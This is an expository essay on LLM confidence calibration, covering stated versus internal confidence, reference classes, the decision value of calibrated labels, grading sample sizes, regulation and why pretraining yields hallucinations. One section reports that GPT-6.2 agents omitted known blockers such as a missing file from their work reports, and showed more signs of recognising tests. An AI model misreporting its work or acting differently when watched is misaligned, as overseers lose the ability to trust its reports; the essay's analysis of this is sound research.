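Faithfulness also requires deciding which of several internal quantities a model's stated confidence should match. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions. It answered 57% correctly but reported near-maximum confidence on 98%. Its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and a simple classifier that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, reached 0.805. The model's internal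 state therefore contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence reflects. It adapts an experiment in which a rodent makes a choice based on a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again. In the first call of the LLM version, the model answers a multiple-choice question. Software records the probability the model gave to the chosen option and calibrates it with a correction fitted on separate questions. In a second call, the model sees its answer and rates how likely that answer is to be correct, either in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or as a number from 0 to 100. In a third call, it decides whether to give the answer to a fictitious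 user or say "I don't know". The first two calls do not mention this decision.

Each confidence signal can predict both whether an answer is correct and whether the model will commit to it. Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a signal predicts each, and called the difference the decision–truth gap. A positive gap means the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness.

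Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each and 500 science and engineering questions with ten options each, all without step-by-step reasoning. They got 54% to 65% of the factual questions right and 29% to 49% of the science and engineering questions. The table gives results across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| | Confidence in words | Confidence as a number | Calibrated token probability |
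|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Decision–truth gap | +0.05 to +0.26 | −0.05 to +0.25 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Median gap | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers excludes one combination, in which Gemma 4 gave the answer 100 over 98% of the time. The third call normally included an instruction to be careful, but neutral wording produced the same pattern.

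A positive gap alone is weak evidence, because if a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off, its confidence will predict the decision very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed from the worded ratings everything that a linear formula could predict from token probabilities. What remained still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. When Kumaran instead removed from the token probabilities what a linear formula could predict from the worded ratings, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for the decision.

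Kumaran repeated the test with four question sets on four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But token probabilities lost their advantage, because stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available. A reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning, and by the final answer the chosen token often has a probability near 1. A toolmaker who uses such a model cannot fix the problem just by displaying the token probability instead.

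The experiments on activations support the same conclusion. A simple classifier predicted whether Gemma 4 would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, using activations from just after the model's answer, before any mention of abstaining. A classifier for correctness reached only 0.66. The decision was much harder to predict before the model had answered (0.68), so most of the signal appeared once it had an answer to assess. Kumaran then took a direction associated with low stated confidence, removed the part shared with token probabilities, and shifted the activations along what remained, which made the model abstain more often. Shifting them the other way had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with.

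Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. The evidence that confidence predicts this decision better than it predicts correctness looks solid, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. The same model rates the answer and decides whether to commit to it, so a mistaken estimate that the answer is right would raise both the rating and the readiness to commit. Part of the rating would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is right. Kumaran allows that the rating may still be a subjective estimate of correctness. On either interpretation, a tenant who reads "95% sure" learns more about whether the tool would give this answer than about whether the answer is right, and the tenant already knows that the tool gave it.

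### Which record applies to one tenant?

A maker could label answers by their past success rate instead of the model's own rating, but every answer belongs to many groups with different success rates. Suppose a tenant with a yearly lease asks tool B a question in Polish and gets an answer labelled 97%. The label matches the success rate of all 700 earlier answers that carried it, but the rate was only 80% for the 70 that went to tenants with yearly leases. Three of those 70 went to Polish speakers, and all three were right, so the tool's record supports labels of 97%, 80% and 100% for the same answer.

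Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His rule excludes the three answers in Polish, but it doesn't settle how many answers would have been enough.

Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability, which dates from the 1960s, handles this by giving each class an interval instead of a single number. At the 95% confidence level, the intervals are roughly 95–98% for answers overall, 69–88% for those about yearly leases and 44–100% for the three in Polish. If neither of two intervals contains the other, they conflict and Kyburg uses the more specific class, so the figure for yearly leases overrides the overall one. If one interval contains the other, he uses the narrower interval, so the three answers in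 Polish change nothing. The tenant's answer gets 69–88%, well below its label.

Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series, denied that a single case has a probability. His view is partly persuasive here, because the notice period is not random. The law already sets it at either 60 or 90 days. A probability for this one claim makes more sense as a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports it.

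### Thin evidence and divided experts

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. A new finding can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

One small trial is weak evidence for a health claim. Suppose 20 people take a supplement and 20 take a placebo, and 12 in the first group and 7 in the second sleep better. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +55, so the supplement may do nothing. The evidence supports "In one trial of 40 people, more of those who took the supplement slept better," but "This supplement improves sleep" overstates it. A faithful tool could still make the stronger claim. If hundreds of websites repeat that claim, the model may produce it in every sample, and the tool would then state it without qualification.

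Medical researchers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites a study of 1,567 treatments and other interventions from Cochrane reviews, which gather and assess the research on a medical question. For the main outcome, only about 10% had high-certainty evidence, while 30% had moderate, 34% low and 24% very low.

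McNeil, the founder of Metafact, argues that chatbots sound equally confident at every level of evidence. The main test cited for this claim put 50 health questions to five free chatbots. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and the chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. But every question had a clear answer, and the researchers worded each one to nudge the chatbot towards a wrong answer. The test therefore shows that chatbots make more errors in some fields than in others, but it doesn't show that they use the same wording for strong and weak evidence. It also used models from 2025. A direct test would take claims from each GRADE level and compare how firmly chatbots state them.

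All three targets run into problems when experts disagree. Suppose half of all housing lawyers read the law as requiring 60 days and half as requiring 90, and no court has ruled. An evaluator has no agreed answer to score against, so the question is unlikely to enter the tool's record. The model may answer "60" every time only because one side has published more. "50%" would report the evidence incompletely, since it would equally describe a profession in which every lawyer was unsure. "Lawyers disagree about this, and no court has decided" is more informative, and a tenant can then plan for either outcome.

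### Evidence or a single number

Cases like these support reporting a tool's evidence along with a probability. Users can then combine that evidence with what they know. A tenant who has seen a newer leaflet can discount the old one. Someone who gets "80%" from two health tools can notice that both rely on the same trial of 40 people, so the second tool adds almost nothing. With only the percentages, the second result would look like independent confirmation.

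The objection is that a decision needs a single number. Anyone who acts has to weigh the chance of being right against the consequences of being wrong. If the tool gives a list of studies instead of a number, the user has to do that weighing and may do it worse than the tool would. The objection is correct for a choice that someone has to make now and only once. Suppose a supplement costs $70, and relief is worth $100 to anyone it helps. With a 60% chance of relief, the expected gain is $0.6 \times 100 - 70 = -10$ dollars, so the supplement isn't worth buying, however strong or weak the evidence for the 60% is.

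If the buyer can wait for more evidence, it matters what the 60% is based on. Large trials may have established that the supplement helps 60% of people, or one small trial may have made it 60% likely that the supplement helps everyone and 40% likely that it helps no one. In the first case, another trial of the same kind would not change the decision. In the second, a large trial would show whether the supplement works. It would have a 60% chance of showing a benefit, in which case the buyer would gain $30, so waiting for it is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ dollars. A buyer who sees only "60%" can't tell which case applies.

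A tool can state both how likely an answer is and how strong the evidence for it is. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change give a likelihood where it can be quantified, and separately rate confidence by the quality of the evidence and the agreement among sources. The tenants' tool could do something similar in one sentence: "Probably 60 days, but this comes from a 2019 leaflet, and I could not find the rule in the statute."

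### An agent's report on its own work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then reports what it did. The report can be misleading even when the agent has complete evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety documentation for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card's summary describes the omitted obstacles as known ones, so the problem was not a lack of information.

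Suppose a coding agent has to correct twelve monthly files of rent records, but the December file is missing. If it reports "All the records are corrected", the statement is false and conflicts with the agent's log. If it instead reports "I corrected the records for January to November, and all tests pass", both claims are true and the model would repeat them in every sample, so the report could score perfectly on calibration and faithfulness. Those measures score only the assertions in an answer, so they don't penalize the report for failing to mention that the December file is missing, and adding "95% sure" would not help the user discover it.

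OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Their frequency in ordinary use is harder to establish because, as Mowshowitz notes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. Ordinary software can fix part of the problem without estimating confidence, by listing every failed step from the log next to the agent's summary.

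## What a tool promises when it promises calibration

The tenants' association has to tell visitors to its website what to expect from its tool. It could write "Our answers are correct" or "Our answers are no surer than they should be". The second sentence promises calibration, which is quite different from promising correct answers.

### The two promises

"Our answers are correct" is a claim about every single answer. If $y_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is correct and 0 when it is not, the association promises that

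$$y_i = 1 \quad \text{for every } i,$$

and one wrong answer breaks the promise. A more cautious maker might promise an accuracy rate instead, such as "99% of our answers are correct". That promise survives an occasional error, but it doesn't help a tenant work out which answers to doubt.

"Our answers are no surer than they should be" compares the confidence $c$ that the tool states with how often it is right. For every confidence level $p$ that the tool uses,

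$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) \ge p.$$

A tool that promises calibration can still make mistakes, but 80% of the answers it marks 80% should be right, and likewise for every other confidence level. This rules out both overconfidence and underconfidence. A promise that at least the stated percentage will be right rules out only overconfidence, so a maker could keep it by marking every answer 1%.

Nobody could test either sentence without more detail. The association would have to say which questions it means, what counts as a correct answer, how large an error it allows and when it last measured. For calibration, it would also have to say whether the tool signals confidence with a percentage, a coloured label or its wording. A complete promise might read: "From July to September, lawyers graded a random sample of our answers about rent and notice periods. Of the answers marked 'confident', 97% were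 correct, give or take two points." Unhedged answers with no label need an accuracy figure too, because a tenant who reads "must give you 60 days' written notice" will take it as close to certain.

### The case for promising calibration

The available evidence does not settle every question. A tenant may not mention the type of lease, or the search may find only an old leaflet. A maker who promises correctness must have the tool decline all such questions, which requires the tool to recognize them. So even the promise of correctness depends on a good estimate of when the tool is likely to be right. A very narrow tool might avoid the problem, for instance by only choosing among fifty answers that lawyers wrote in advance, but it could still choose the wrong one.

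The next premise is that people can act on graded confidence. A tenant might rely on an answer marked 97% but call a lawyer about one marked 57%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives a theorem in support. If a predictor is perfectly calibrated, users who treat each stated probability as the true one do at least as well on average as they would with any other rule for turning those probabilities into actions. To see why, let $u(a,1)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the answer is correct and $u(a,0)$ the payoff when it is wrong. A share $p$ of the answers marked $p$ are correct, so taking action $a$ on all of them pays, on average,

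$$p\,u(a,1) + (1-p)\,u(a,0).$$

Users who take a calibrated label at face value correctly calculate each action's expected loss, so the action that looks best to them is the best. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) stresses that this guarantee holds for every loss function. The tool's maker therefore doesn't need to know whether a particular tenant would lose $50 or their home because of a wrong answer.

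The theorem compares only rules that use the label alone, so a tenant who has also seen a newer leaflet may do better by combining the two. It also assumes that the user picks the action with the best expected payoff. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that the value of calibrated predictions to decision makers depends on assumptions like these. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) says that the link between calibration and good decisions "quickly breaks down" in real applications, and proposes more conservative decision rules for forecasts that are only partly calibrated.

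Finally, a maker can test a rate and keep to it. A few hundred graded answers can show whether about 90% of the answers marked 90% are right, whereas no finite test can confirm that every answer is correct. If the rate has fallen to 84%, the maker can relabel those answers 84% the same day without retraining the model. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls perfect calibration an ideal that nobody achieves in practice, so an honest promise includes a tolerance. Some methods also attach a statistical guarantee to the rate.

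### What graded confidence is worth

Tools A and B from the earlier comparison allow a rough calculation. Tool A gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and marks all of them 99%. Tool B gets only 850 right, but it marks 700 answers 97% and the other 300 answers 57%, and both labels are accurate. Suppose that checking an answer, say by calling a lawyer, costs 1 unit and always finds the right answer, while an error that nobody catches costs $L$ units. Checking an answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worthwhile when

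$$(1-p)\,L > 1.$$

Suppose an uncaught error counts as a loss of 20 and each check as a loss of 1. Tool A's users should check everything, because each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so leaving it unchecked means an average loss of 2. Checking all 1,000 answers brings their total loss to 1,000. Tool B's users should check only the 300 less sure answers. Those checks add up to 300, and the 21 errors among the other 700 answers add $21 \times 20 = 420$, so the total loss is 720, which is lower than tool A's even though tool B is less accurate.

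If an error costs only 2, checking isn't worthwhile even for the answers marked 57%, where it would save 0.86 on average. So nobody checks anything, and tool A wins by 200 to 300 because it makes fewer mistakes.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Tool A, if users know it is right 90% of the time | Tool A, if users believe the 99% label | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 405 |
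| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 720 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Tool B is cheaper than a well-understood tool A when an error costs between about 3.8 and 33 times as much as a check. Below that range, accuracy matters more than calibration, and above it, users of both tools check every answer, so the tools cost the same.

The middle column shows the loss from a false label. Users who believe the 99% don't check anything unless an error would lose them more than 100, so when each error loses them 20, they lose 2,000 instead of 1,000. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* measures miscalibration by this kind of loss, the payoff users give up by trusting a miscalibrated predictor.

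The calculation also shows that a label has to be most accurate near the confidence level where checking stops being worthwhile. If an error is 20 times as bad as having to check, that level is 95%. If the true rate behind the 57% label were 65%, users would still be right to check, but if the true rate behind the 97% label were 94%, they would skip a check they should make. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, makes the general point that good calibration is essential where the best choice switches from one action to another. The switch comes at different confidence levels for different users, because they differ in how bad an error is compared with having to check.

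### Objections

A calibrated tool can still leave individual tenants with large losses. Of the 720 units that tool B costs, 420 fall on 21 tenants who read "97%", sensibly did not check, and lost 20 each. With tool A, every tenant checks and pays 1, and nobody loses 20. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that calibration makes predictions useful over finite sets of them. An adviser who handles hundreds of the tool's answers a year has such a set, but a tenant with one question does not. The label still gives that tenant a sound basis for a decision, but it does not protect them from the result. Tenants who could not bear the loss can set a higher threshold and check the 97% answers too, which they could not do sensibly if the label were false. The association could also compensate the 21 tenants, at an average cost of 0.42 per question.

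The promise also stops holding when tenants start asking new kinds of question. Suppose a law on deposits changes, and 100 of the next 700 answers marked 97% are about the new rules. If the tool gets 60 of those right and keeps its old record on the rest, only about 92% of the answers marked 97% will be correct, and a tenant asking about a deposit will have only a 60% chance of a correct answer. A promised accuracy rate would fail in the same way. The association can limit its promise to the topics it has graded and mark other answers "not yet tested". This works for changes it notices, such as a new statute, but not for a new type of question that looks like an old one.

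A more technical complaint is that a maker can keep the promise without telling users which answers to doubt, as tool C does by marking every answer 85%. Tool C's label still has some value. With an error cost of 20, users who believe it will correctly check everything, for a total of 1,000, whereas users who believed a 99% label on the same answers would lose 3,000. But tool B's users lose only 720, and calibration alone does not explain the difference. A maker should therefore publish how many answers got each label and how many of those were right, so that anyone can see whether the labels separate good answers from bad ones.

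Others object that calibration moves work from the maker to the user. Tool B leaves 300 answers to check, and some tenants can't check them cheaply. A tenant who would lose a day's pay to see a lawyer might face a cost of 10 per check. With an error cost of 20, that tenant should check only answers marked below 50%, and neither of tool B's labels is that low. The tenant would then bear an expected loss of 8.6 on each answer marked 57%. But the association can use the labels to send the 300 doubtful answers to a volunteer before any tenant sees them.

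When a tenant loses money, courts may not accept a maker's defense that the label gave fair warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told that he could apply for a discount after flying. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The chatbot had given no sign of doubt, so the case doesn't settle how much a clear label would have helped the airline.

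### Does rising accuracy make calibration unnecessary?

If models soon answer almost everything correctly, users may have little need for labels. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the best current evidence. It tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter standard, which requires a model to get every variant in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

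Small differences in accuracy on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and 29.4 points on the second. The stricter measure is the relevant one for someone who uses a tool many times a day, or for an agent that carries out a long series of steps.

GPT-6.2 Astra's own results also show why asking again is a poor substitute for a confidence label. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8%, which would give it a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row if its errors were independent. The actual rate was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. A user who repeated one of those questions would rarely have seen a correct answer. Because the errors recur on the same questions, a good label could in principle mark them as doubtful.

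The test overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the designers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four volunteers solved. Misreading images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, but that problem matters little to a tool that answers questions about statutes. The results show that high accuracy can hide unreliability, but they don't give an error rate for the tenants' tool.

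How often a model hedges when it is wrong reveals little about its calibration. Kelly and colleagues had an LLM judge label whether wrong answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers did not label correct answers this way, so a model with a high rate may be good at spotting its mistakes or may just hedge often, whether it is right or wrong.

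The objection holds when errors are cheap. If a tool is right 98% of the time, checking every answer is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 50 times as much as a check. When errors are expensive, labels are still useful. Suppose such a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, each error costs $100, and each check costs $1. Checking everything costs $1,000 and checking nothing costs $2,000. If 15 of the errors are among the 50 answers labeled doubtful, checking only those 50 costs $550 in total, including the five errors missed.

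Higher accuracy may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox" in which people may rely uncritically on a system as it becomes more accurate, and drop the checks that would have exposed its mistakes. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it fits the arithmetic above. A user who rightly stops checking a tool that is 98% accurate for everyday questions may not start again when the stakes rise.

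### How many answers to grade

To verify a label, someone has to grade a random sample of the answers that carry it. If the true success rate is $p$, the number of answers needed to estimate it within a margin $d$, at the usual 95% confidence level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For a group marked 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384 answers. If a lawyer needs ten minutes per answer, the work takes 64 hours. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple the sample to about 1,540.

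The number of answers needed also depends on the label. A group marked 57% needs about 1,050 answers for a margin of error of three points, because outcomes vary most when the success rate is near one half. A group marked 97% needs only about 125, but that margin is too wide if users check only answers marked below 95%. A margin of one point would take about 1,120 answers.

The maker must test the labels on answers it did not use to set them. Otherwise, a label adjusted to match the observed success rate will look perfectly calibrated even if it is unreliable on new questions. Kelly and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

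The answers should also be independent. If a tool answers 96 questions four times each, grading the answers yields 384 verdicts, but these provide much less information than verdicts on 384 different questions would. Kelly and colleagues therefore treated each group of four variants as one unit when they calculated their margins of error.

Grader mistakes can also distort the result. Suppose the tool's 97% label is accurate but the grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The observed success rate will be $0.97 \times 0.95 + 0.03 \times 0.05$, about 92%, and the tool will seem overconfident. Kelly and colleagues used an LLM as the grader and had a second model from another company review the failures. The second model judged only 3% of the answers marked wrong to be possibly correct or defensible. This check could not find wrong answers that the grader had marked correct,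 so a maker should also review a sample of the apparent successes.

### Groups of users and new versions of the model

A tool's labels may be accurate for tenants overall but not for some groups, as when answers labeled 97% had a success rate of 80% for yearly leases. If a tenth of a 384-answer sample comes from tenants with yearly leases, the association has 38 graded answers for them. For a 90% label, the margin of error is then nearly ten points, so the sample would reveal a large gap between the label and the actual success rate but not a moderate one.

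Precise figures for every group would require grading 4,608 answers, 384 for each of the twelve combinations of two tenancy types, three languages and two labels. The association could more realistically grade extra answers from groups where it has reason to expect trouble, such as tenants who write in a language with few legal documents. For each group, it can then publish the rate with its margin of error, or state that it has not tested that group.

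Each result also applies to only one version of the tool, and the association may not control when the version changes. While Kelly and colleagues were building their test, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tool built on the old model would have started giving the new model's answers, with labels nobody had tested on them.

A tool can lose its calibration even when its model improves. Claude Fable 5.1 got 85.7% of the questions right on a single try, and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 93.4%. If a tool had labeled every answer from the older model 86% and kept that label after the update, the label would have been more than seven points too low. Accuracy also depends on settings. When the researchers gave Gemini 4 Carbon less reasoning effort, the share of groups it answered without any error fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. An operator who reduces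 effort to save money should therefore test the labels again.

After every change, the association could rerun a fixed set of graded questions to see quickly whether the answers had changed, and grade a fresh sample of tenants' current questions to check whether the labels still fit real use. With separate samples of 384 answers before and after an update, a 90% label's success rate has to change by more than about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

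### What model developers report

A tool's maker may not be able to get a calibration figure from the developer of the underlying model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine model families in 2026, and none contained one. The nine were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. OpenAI had included calibration results in its earlier report on GPT-4.

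The two researchers call their review an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. It doesn't cover GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so reports on the newest models may be better. They want leaderboards to add a column for calibration and paper reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a flaw in the method, comparable to omitting basic training settings.

Published figures would help makers choose a model, but the tenants' association would still have to grade its own tool's answers, because the tool adds a search function, instructions and labels to the model.

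### How the law treats accuracy claims

Regulators have so far paid more attention to promises of correctness. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General's office announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. The press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, states that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's article *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The office alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals.

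Such a low rate is very hard to verify. When graders find no errors in $n$ outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The settlement runs for five years, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. If the company advertises such a figure, it must disclose what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor. It also agreed to make sure that hospital staff know how far they can rely on its products, as Becker's Hospital Review notes in *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. HIPAA Journal reported the company's reply that the industry has no agreed classification of hallucinations. The lack of a shared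 classification is a good reason for the disclosure rule, because a company that alone decides which errors are "severe" can lower its advertised rate by narrowing the definition.

The settlement is an agreement with one company, and no court ruled on the claims. It concerned error rates rather than how sure the summaries sounded, but its disclosure terms would suit a promise of calibration equally well. They would also be a useful test for makers who have advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations.

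The European Union's AI Act directly regulates accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. According to the Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, any changes to the system that the provider had planned at the time of its initial assessment and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. Where applicable, they must also help organizations that use the system interpret its output.

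Neither article mentions calibration or stated confidence. A provider could declare a calibration figure among its metrics, and a confidence label with a known success rate would help users interpret the output. But a provider could also meet the wording of the accuracy rule with a tool like tool A, by declaring that 90% of its answers are correct while marking every answer as 99% confident. The duty to make the output interpretable might prohibit this, though the Act doesn't say so. Li and colleagues criticize EU law more broadly for making accuracy central to compliance, and describe US law as a patchwork of consumer protection, competition and sector-specific rules.

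The EU has also delayed these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites the late preparation of technical standards as one source of difficulty. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and critical infrastructure. High-risk AI within regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, so providers still have no official standard for what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

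The tenants' tool would probably fall outside these rules. In its examples for the justice system, the European Commission gives a high-risk classification to software that helps judges apply the law to a case. It does not consider court website chatbots to be assisting judges when they tell the public about deadlines and procedures. An association's advice tool is closer to those chatbots, so a tenant misled by a false "97%" would more likely have to rely on ordinary consumer or liability law.

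## Why language models sound surer than they should

The tenants' association can measure how overconfident its tool is, but much of that overconfidence comes from the underlying model, which the association did not train. The model's tendency to make confident errors begins in pretraining. Later stages of training reduce it in some ways and increase it in others.

### Errors from error-free text

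A model will repeat some of the falsehoods in its training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would produce errors even if every training text were true. Their proof compares writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. In the judging task, half the texts are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, count the model as judging the text valid, and otherwise as judging it an error. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of texts it misjudges (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), and let $\mathrm{err}$ be the probability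 that a text it writes is an error. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. When both terms are near zero, a model writes errors at least twice as often as it misjudges them.

The factor of two comes from both kinds of misjudgment. The first is accepting an error as valid. Each such error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The second is rejecting valid texts. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the judging task. A calibrated model also devotes about 30% of its output to texts with such low probabilities. Valid texts can fill very little of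 that 30%, because there are few of them and each has a tiny probability. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors, so their share of the output is again about twice the 15% misjudged in the judging task.

The bound can be very close to the model's true error rate. Suppose the training text always gives a date when it discusses someone's birthday, but never mentions one particular person. With no information about that person, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the texts in the judging task. The bound is $2 \times 0.5 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. OpenAI compares the problem to training an image classifier to tell pets' birthdays from their photos, which no algorithm could do well.

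### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues show how to estimate the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from the training text. If the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the theorem predicts errors on at least roughly 20% of birthday questions.

The model may have memorized the 20 million birthdays that appear only once in the training text, but they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new by the share of items seen exactly once so far. If 20% of the birthday statements appear only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text, and the model can only guess the answers.

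In full, with $s$ for the share of one-off facts, $N$ for the number of training examples and $m$ for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the bound is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. In the example, $m$ is 364 and the corrections come to about two percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum is 18% when $\delta$ is zero. With only a million statements it would be 8%. The researchers also prove that some calibrated method can get its error rate down to about $s$, so the bound can't be raised much.

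The theorem explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It explains invented book and article references less well. Most publications appear in several places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, yet models have often made references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their extreme example of a poor model predicts each word from only the previous two. It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong however much text it trains on.

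### How a calibrated model produces falsehoods

The bound implies that good calibration makes errors unavoidable. For the texts to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off, $\delta$ is the difference between their share of the training text and their share of the model's output. Pretraining tends to shrink this difference, because whenever the shares differ, the model could predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities of all these texts up or down.

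A model could avoid every false statement by always writing "I don't know". But the training text usually gives a date, so the model's output would be very different from that text. Its $\delta$ would be close to 1, and the theorem would no longer imply that the model must make errors.

The paradox arises because "calibration" can refer to either a model's token probabilities or the confidence its text expresses. The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is calibrated in the first sense, because each date has about a 0.3% chance of being right. But when the software picks one of those dates and prints "She was born on 10 September," the sentence expresses far too much confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect an assistant that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated as measured by $\delta$, since it has to abstain where its training text would have supplied a date.

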